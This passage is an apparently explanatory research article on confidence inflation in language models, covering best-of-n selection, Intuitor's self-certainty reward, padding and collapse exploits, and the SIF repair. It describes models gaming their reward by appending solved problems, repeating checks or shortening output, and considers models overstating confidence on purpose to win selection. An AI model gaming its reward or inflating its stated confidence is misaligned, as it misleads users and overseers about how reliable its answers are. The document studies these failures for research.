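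Like shared credit, training only on the kept answer would leave the stated confidences arbitrary. Adding the RLCR reward for each attempt would fix this in the four-attempt example. If the other attempts' confidences are accurate, a weak attempt that overstates its confidence receives a larger Brier penalty. It also loses credit on average when it displaces a strong attempt, and gains none on average when it beats another weak one.

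## How confidence becomes inflated under selection and training

The training methods in the previous section check confidence against known answers. Without that check, confidence can become inflated in three ways. A selector can pick out unusually high scores even if the model doesn't change, a model with information about the selection rule can overstate its confidence so that its attempt is selected, and training can reward confidence itself.

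### Selection from a fixed model

When the weights stay fixed, the model does not learn to overstate its confidence. Selection only changes which attempts the user sees, and this effect is limited. Let u be the share of the model's possible responses to a question that have a lower confidence score than a given response. For a single attempt, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the most confident of n attempts, u has probability density nuⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n attempts can be the most confident and the other n − 1 must all score lower.

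The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of the ratio between them. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence of best-of-n from a single attempt is

log n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties between scores can only make it smaller. In nats (natural-logarithm units), the limit is about 0.6 for 4 attempts, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64. The ratio nuⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so keeping one of 64 attempts makes any kind of response at most 64 times as common as in single runs. Selection cannot introduce a trick that the model never produces.

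Selection can still fail if the highest scores belong to rare wrong answers. In a toy model from *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, 80% of responses are wrong and have low certainty, 19% are right and have medium certainty, and 1% are wrong but have the highest certainty. A selector that keeps the most certain of n attempts is right if at least one attempt is right and none is a highly certain wrong answer. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.8ⁿ.

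| Attempts | Kept answer is right | Kept answer is the highly certain wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% |
| 4 | 55% | 4% |
| 16 | 82% | 15% |
| 64 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 8% | 92% |

Accuracy peaks at about 15 attempts and then falls, even though the attempts themselves are no worse. Kong and colleagues saw a similar drop on real programming problems as the number of attempts approached 128.

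Wrong answers with high confidence are sometimes common. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers. When a correct factual answer was paired with a fabrication, the correct one had the higher confidence in only 28% to 36% of pairs. If two attempts at the same question followed this pattern, and each was right half the time, keeping the more confident one would lower accuracy by 7 to 11 points. The pairs seem to come from different questions, though, so selecting among attempts at the same question could lower accuracy less, or not at all.

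### Overstating on purpose

Under private credit, an attempt does best by reporting 100% confidence, but a model can act on that deliberately only if it knows the selection rule. No published experiment seems to have tested whether stated confidence rises when a model is told that the most confident answer will be kept, or when attempts compete to be chosen.

The nearest evidence comes from *CRAwDAD* (2025), in which two models debated questions about cause and effect and could change their answers after reading each other's arguments. They conceded more often to a more confident opponent, so overstating its confidence could help a model win. But the experiment doesn't test whether models overstate their confidence for that reason, and the more confident opponents may have had better arguments.

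A direct test could borrow from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which proposes putting the scoring rule in the prompt. Its example tells the model the penalty for a mistake and how confident it should be before it answers. Researchers could do the same for selection. They would first collect a set of answers, then ask for the model's confidence in each one under different instructions:

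| What the prompt says | Report that earns the most |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how anyone will use the number | – |
| Every attempt pays a Brier penalty | The true chance of being right |
| The most confident attempt is kept, and only that attempt earns a point if right | 100% |
| The most confident attempt is kept, and all attempts earn a point if it is right | Any numbers that put the attempts in the honest order |
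| The least confident attempt is kept, and only that attempt earns a point if right | 0% |

The answers need to be final before the model is told about the competition. Otherwise, the model might work harder on them, which would justify some extra confidence.

Models overstate their confidence even without competition, so the result to look for is the change from the plain request. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* asked models for their confidence in each of the four options of multiple-choice questions. The four numbers should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers measured confidence, their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it presented the answer as a user's.

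Keeping the least confident attempt is a useful comparison because many models already report 95% or 100% confidence, which leaves little room to rise but plenty of room to fall. It also distinguishes models that adjust their stated confidence to be selected from models that state higher numbers merely because the prompt mentions confidence. The second group would state higher numbers whether the most or the least confident attempt is kept.

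If reported confidence didn't change, the result would be hard to interpret. In earlier experiments, models hardly abstained more when the penalty for errors rose, so a model might report the same confidence only because it hadn't worked out what the rule rewards. Researchers could check by asking it which report would earn the highest reward. They should also measure the accuracy of the selected attempts, because a general rise in confidence doesn't harm selection unless weak attempts catch up with strong ones in confidence.

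### Rewarding self-certainty

Training can inflate confidence even if the model never reasons about the selection rule, because training makes high-scoring text more common. The clearest case is Intuitor, a training method that *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced and that needs no answer key. Intuitor uses GRPO, the group-based training algorithm described earlier, but replaces the reward for a right answer with self-certainty, Kang and colleagues' score for how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform.

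Intuitor uses the version of GRPO that divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts with certainty scores of 20, 21, 21 and 22 get advantages of about −1.2, 0, 0 and 1.2. These advantages stay the same if every score rises by 5, or if the gaps between scores shrink to a hundredth of a point. An attempt gets credit only for being more certain than the others, so a wrong attempt can get as much credit as a right one. As the model becomes more certain in general, the group's average rises too, so training keeps pushing certainty up.

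It worked surprisingly well at first. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 problems from MATH, with seven attempts at each:

| Training of Qwen2.5-3B | GSM8K | MATH-500 | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 54.4% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| Reward for right answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Intuitor | 79.2% | 61.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |

Intuitor nearly matched training with the answers on maths and did better on the two sets of code questions. Using 14 attempts per question instead of seven raised its MATH-500 accuracy to 64.4%.

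Some of this improvement probably came from learning to respond in the expected way. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K. Before training, it often produced repetitive nonsense when given a chat-style prompt, and 58 updates without any reference answers are unlikely to have taught it that much arithmetic.

### Padding the response

Zhao and colleagues also tried computing the reward with a frozen copy of the original model. Around the 100th update, the model they were training learned to answer the question and then append a different, already solved problem. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed.

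Adding a solved problem to a response can raise its self-certainty because self-certainty is an average over tokens. If a 500-token answer has an average score of 20 and a 500-token solved problem has an average of 24, the combined response scores 22, although the answer itself hasn't changed.

Within about a hundred updates, training for high self-certainty produced extra text of a kind that raises the score, though extra length may not raise it by itself. Kang and colleagues had found that self-certainty mostly didn't rise with response length, which suggested that padding couldn't manipulate it, and Zhao and colleagues cited this advantage over other scores as a reason for using it. But the earlier finding came from models that hadn't been trained to score well.

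"Learning to Reason without External Rewards" argues that the scorer should change along with the model. When the researchers computed self-certainty with the current model instead of the frozen copy, the exploit didn't appear and training remained stable. On MATH-500, self-certainty also separated right answers from wrong ones better after Intuitor than after training with the correct answers.

Other results in the same paper make this reply less reassuring, because an updated scorer wasn't enough by itself to keep training stable. The original settings failed immediately with Qwen2.5-7B. That model already tended to solve the given problem and then start on an unrelated one, and training made it do this more often. Zhao and colleagues got stable training by simplifying the prompt, lowering the learning rate and generating more attempts per question.

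Other confidence scores led to other exploits:

- With total log-probability as the reward, responses quickly became shorter, because every extra token lowers the total.
- With average log-probability, they became too long, because predictable text raises the average.
- With negative entropy, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up writing the same character whatever the prompt was.

### Collapse with an updated scorer

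In October 2026, *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reported training three small models for 115 updates with Intuitor's reward, computed by the current model. All three improved early and then got worse. Between updates 30 and 80, the average self-certainty of Qwen3-1.7B rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0 between updates 20 and 40. Zhao and colleagues' main runs with small models lasted 58 updates, so some of them may have ended before a decline began.

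In one of the paper's examples of this extra certainty, the model had to find the sum of the proper divisors of the sum of the proper divisors of 284. The proper divisors of 284 are 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142, which add up to 220, and those of 220 add up to 284, the correct answer. Early in Intuitor training, the model got this right with a self-certainty of 93.7. At the end of training, it calculated that 284/2 is 142 but left 142 off its list, then repeatedly checked the incomplete list. That response was wrong and about a third longer, yet its self-certainty was 101.6. Repeated checks are easy to predict, so they raise the score whether or not they catch the mistake.

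Programming problems gave a similar result, except that responses usually shrank. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026), which shares two authors with Intuitor, compared four confidence rewards with a reward for passing tests, training a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6,753 problems. With self-certainty as the reward and 16 attempts per problem, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 15.2% around update 50 and fell to 9.3% by update 200. The average response shrank from about 7,350 tokens to under 650. With the reward for passing tests, accuracy was 15.4% at update 100 and responses were still about 5,300 tokens long.

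Self-certainty rose fastest with 16 attempts per problem. By update 90, responses in that run had fallen below 1,000 tokens. The run with 8 attempts ended after 80 updates and the run with 12 ended after 70, both with responses of 3,000 to 3,200 tokens and accuracy above 14%. Both might have collapsed later, so these results show that more attempts bring a faster collapse but not whether fewer attempts prevent one.

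Jin and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities drift from those of the original model. With the penalty, self-certainty rose more slowly and accuracy was still 13.0% at update 80, but responses had already shrunk to about 1,460 tokens. More random sampling didn't help either. Accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 15.8%, but ended at 11.0%.

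After training on self-certainty, confidence was higher for both right and wrong programs, and the two groups' scores overlapped more than after training with tests. This overlap is the most damaging result for a selector, and it conflicts with the better separation Zhao and colleagues found on MATH-500. The code model had gone through more updates and was already collapsing, which may explain the conflict, but the models and tasks also differed.

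The damage was also harder to undo after longer training. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to the reward for passing tests after 50 updates, the model reached 15.1%, about the same as when they used the test reward from the start. When they switched after 105 updates, it reached only 12.0% in the 40 updates they allowed. Once a model's attempts are nearly identical, training has little to compare. Models trained on two of the other confidence scores recovered better from a late switch.

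### Training on selected winners

Developers might also train the model to imitate the attempts that a selector keeps, which can spread a trick that selection alone would keep rare. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 contains padding that always earns the highest score. Keeping the best of eight attempts raises the share with padding to 0.8%. If the model learns to imitate the kept attempts exactly, and the developers repeat the process, the share rises to 6% in the second round, 40% in the third and 98% in the fourth. Each round stays within the limit for eight attempts, but four rounds have the same effect as keeping the best of 8⁴ = 4,096 attempts.

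Imitating the kept attempts can also teach a model to state their confidence without gaining the ability that justified it. In the four-attempt example, the model honestly reports 90% confidence in 68% of the kept attempts and 30% in the rest. The average report is 71%, which matches the accuracy of those attempts. If the model learns to find the strong approach as often as it appears in the kept attempts, its new reports will be accurate. If it only learns to write "90%" that often, while its attempts are still right 45% of the time, its average report will be 26 points too high.

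*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* reports the closest experiment, a variant of Intuitor that gave 1 point to the two attempts with the highest self-certainty out of eight for each question and nothing to the other six. Qwen3-1.7B reached 75.9% on MATH after 20 updates, higher than with the ordinary Intuitor reward. Its accuracy then fell to 64.7% by update 60, 21.8% by update 80 and 6.1% by update 115.

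This is a single run, and it rewarded winners instead of having the model copy them. But because both winners got the same reward however certain they were, the collapse came from which attempts won, not from a few attempts with enormous scores dominating training.

Training on fewer of the attempts only slowed the decline. With the ordinary Intuitor reward, runs that randomly discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of the attempts all peaked at about 73% accuracy, then ended at 0%, 3.1% and 15.1%, respectively.

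### A repair that compares whole profiles

The October paper's fix, selective internal feedback (SIF), makes it harder for an attempt to win with a small amount of very predictable text. It sorts the tokens of each response from most to least certain and averages self-certainty within each of ten 100-token windows, spread evenly over the sorted list. One attempt beats another only if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten windows. An attempt earns 1 point if it beats at least three quarters of the other attempts at the question, and 0 otherwise.

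SIF also excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens from training, which blocks the easiest way of shrinking responses, and it skips questions on which every remaining attempt earns the same reward. Under Intuitor, by contrast, some attempt almost always scores above average, so training reinforces it even when the scores carry no information.

The paper trained three models on MATH and averaged their accuracy over 12 sets of maths and science questions:

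| Model | Before training | Intuitor, best version | SIF, final version | Reward for right answers, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The comparison gives Intuitor an advantage because choosing its best version requires a test set with answers. SIF still performed better without such a choice. On both Qwen models, SIF even beat training with the answers, though confirming this would take repeated runs.

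SIF didn't stop the decline completely. In one comparison, the accuracy of its training responses fell from 75.2% in the middle of training to 71.1% at the end, while Intuitor's fell from 68.6% to 24.6%.

It is also unclear how much the windows contribute. The version without them rewards an attempt if its average self-certainty exceeds that of three quarters of the others. With eight attempts, this rewards the top two, which is the same rule that later collapsed to 6.1%. Yet after 40 updates on the test questions, this version averaged 46.8% over five sets, compared with 47.2% for full SIF and 42.7% for Intuitor. Either 40 updates were too few for the collapse to appear, or training on the test questions delayed it, so a longer test might show a larger gap between this version and full SIF.

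### When confidence and correctness agree

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation for both the early gains and the later collapse. Rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers strengthen the preferences it already has. This helps when the preferred answers are mostly right and does harm when they are mostly wrong.

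They prove this for majority voting, where an attempt earns 1 point if it gives the most common answer. If that answer has probability p, the best policy under the reward and a drift penalty of strength β gives it probability

p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% in three full rounds. Actual updates move only part of the way each time, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. The proof doesn't cover self-certainty, because the model's predictions can be far from uniform at every step of a response that isn't its most likely one.

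The toy model from the October paper fills part of this gap. In it, training on certainty first moves probability from uncertain wrong responses to right ones, whose share rises from 19% to a peak of 52%. Further training moves probability to highly certain wrong responses, and the share of right ones falls to zero while average certainty keeps rising. The authors chose the numbers to produce this pattern, so the model shows only that such a reversal can happen.

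He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding average log-probability. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome depended on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually right, which also determines whether selection by confidence works.

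Experiments by He and colleagues provide the main evidence that training on self-certainty does not inevitably collapse. On about 17,000 maths problems, training stayed stable with 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts per question, although it improved accuracy very little. In the code study, by contrast, training with 16 attempts collapsed rapidly. The two studies used different models and kinds of problems, and neither shows which difference was responsible. When He and colleagues used majority voting instead, larger groups of attempts did lead to collapse, as in the code study. Training collapsed within 180 updates with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but not with 8 or fewer.

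This fits with Zhao and colleagues getting better results from 14 attempts than from seven. A larger group makes the comparison less noisy, so training follows the reward more closely. The model therefore improves faster in a short run but can also reach the exploit sooner if training continues.

Collapse also depends on the amount of training data. With majority voting as the reward, training on 32 or 128 problems remained stable for 600 updates, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model's behavior only locally. They consider these rewards safest for brief training on the questions a user wants answered.

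A reward based on a model's checks of its own answers can stay useful for longer during training than one based on its confidence. He et al. had models combine given numbers to reach a target, then judge whether their own expressions were correct. The judgments became less accurate around update 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered, and final accuracy was higher than with a confidence reward. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, so this result may not carry over to questions where checking is as hard as answering.

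If an answer key is available, certainty can play a smaller role in the reward. *Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) kept the reward for right answers and added a small one for certainty on easy questions or uncertainty on hard ones. A question counts as hard if more than 40% of the model's attempts at it fail. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy by 2.9 points on the 2024 AIME and 1.3 points on the 2025 AIME compared with the ordinary reward. (The published formula for certainty has the wrong sign, so using it as written would reward the opposite behavior.) Rewarding uncertainty on hard questions should reduce overconfidence on them. But the added reward treats right and wrong attempts at a question alike, so it doesn't teach the model to be more certain of the right ones.
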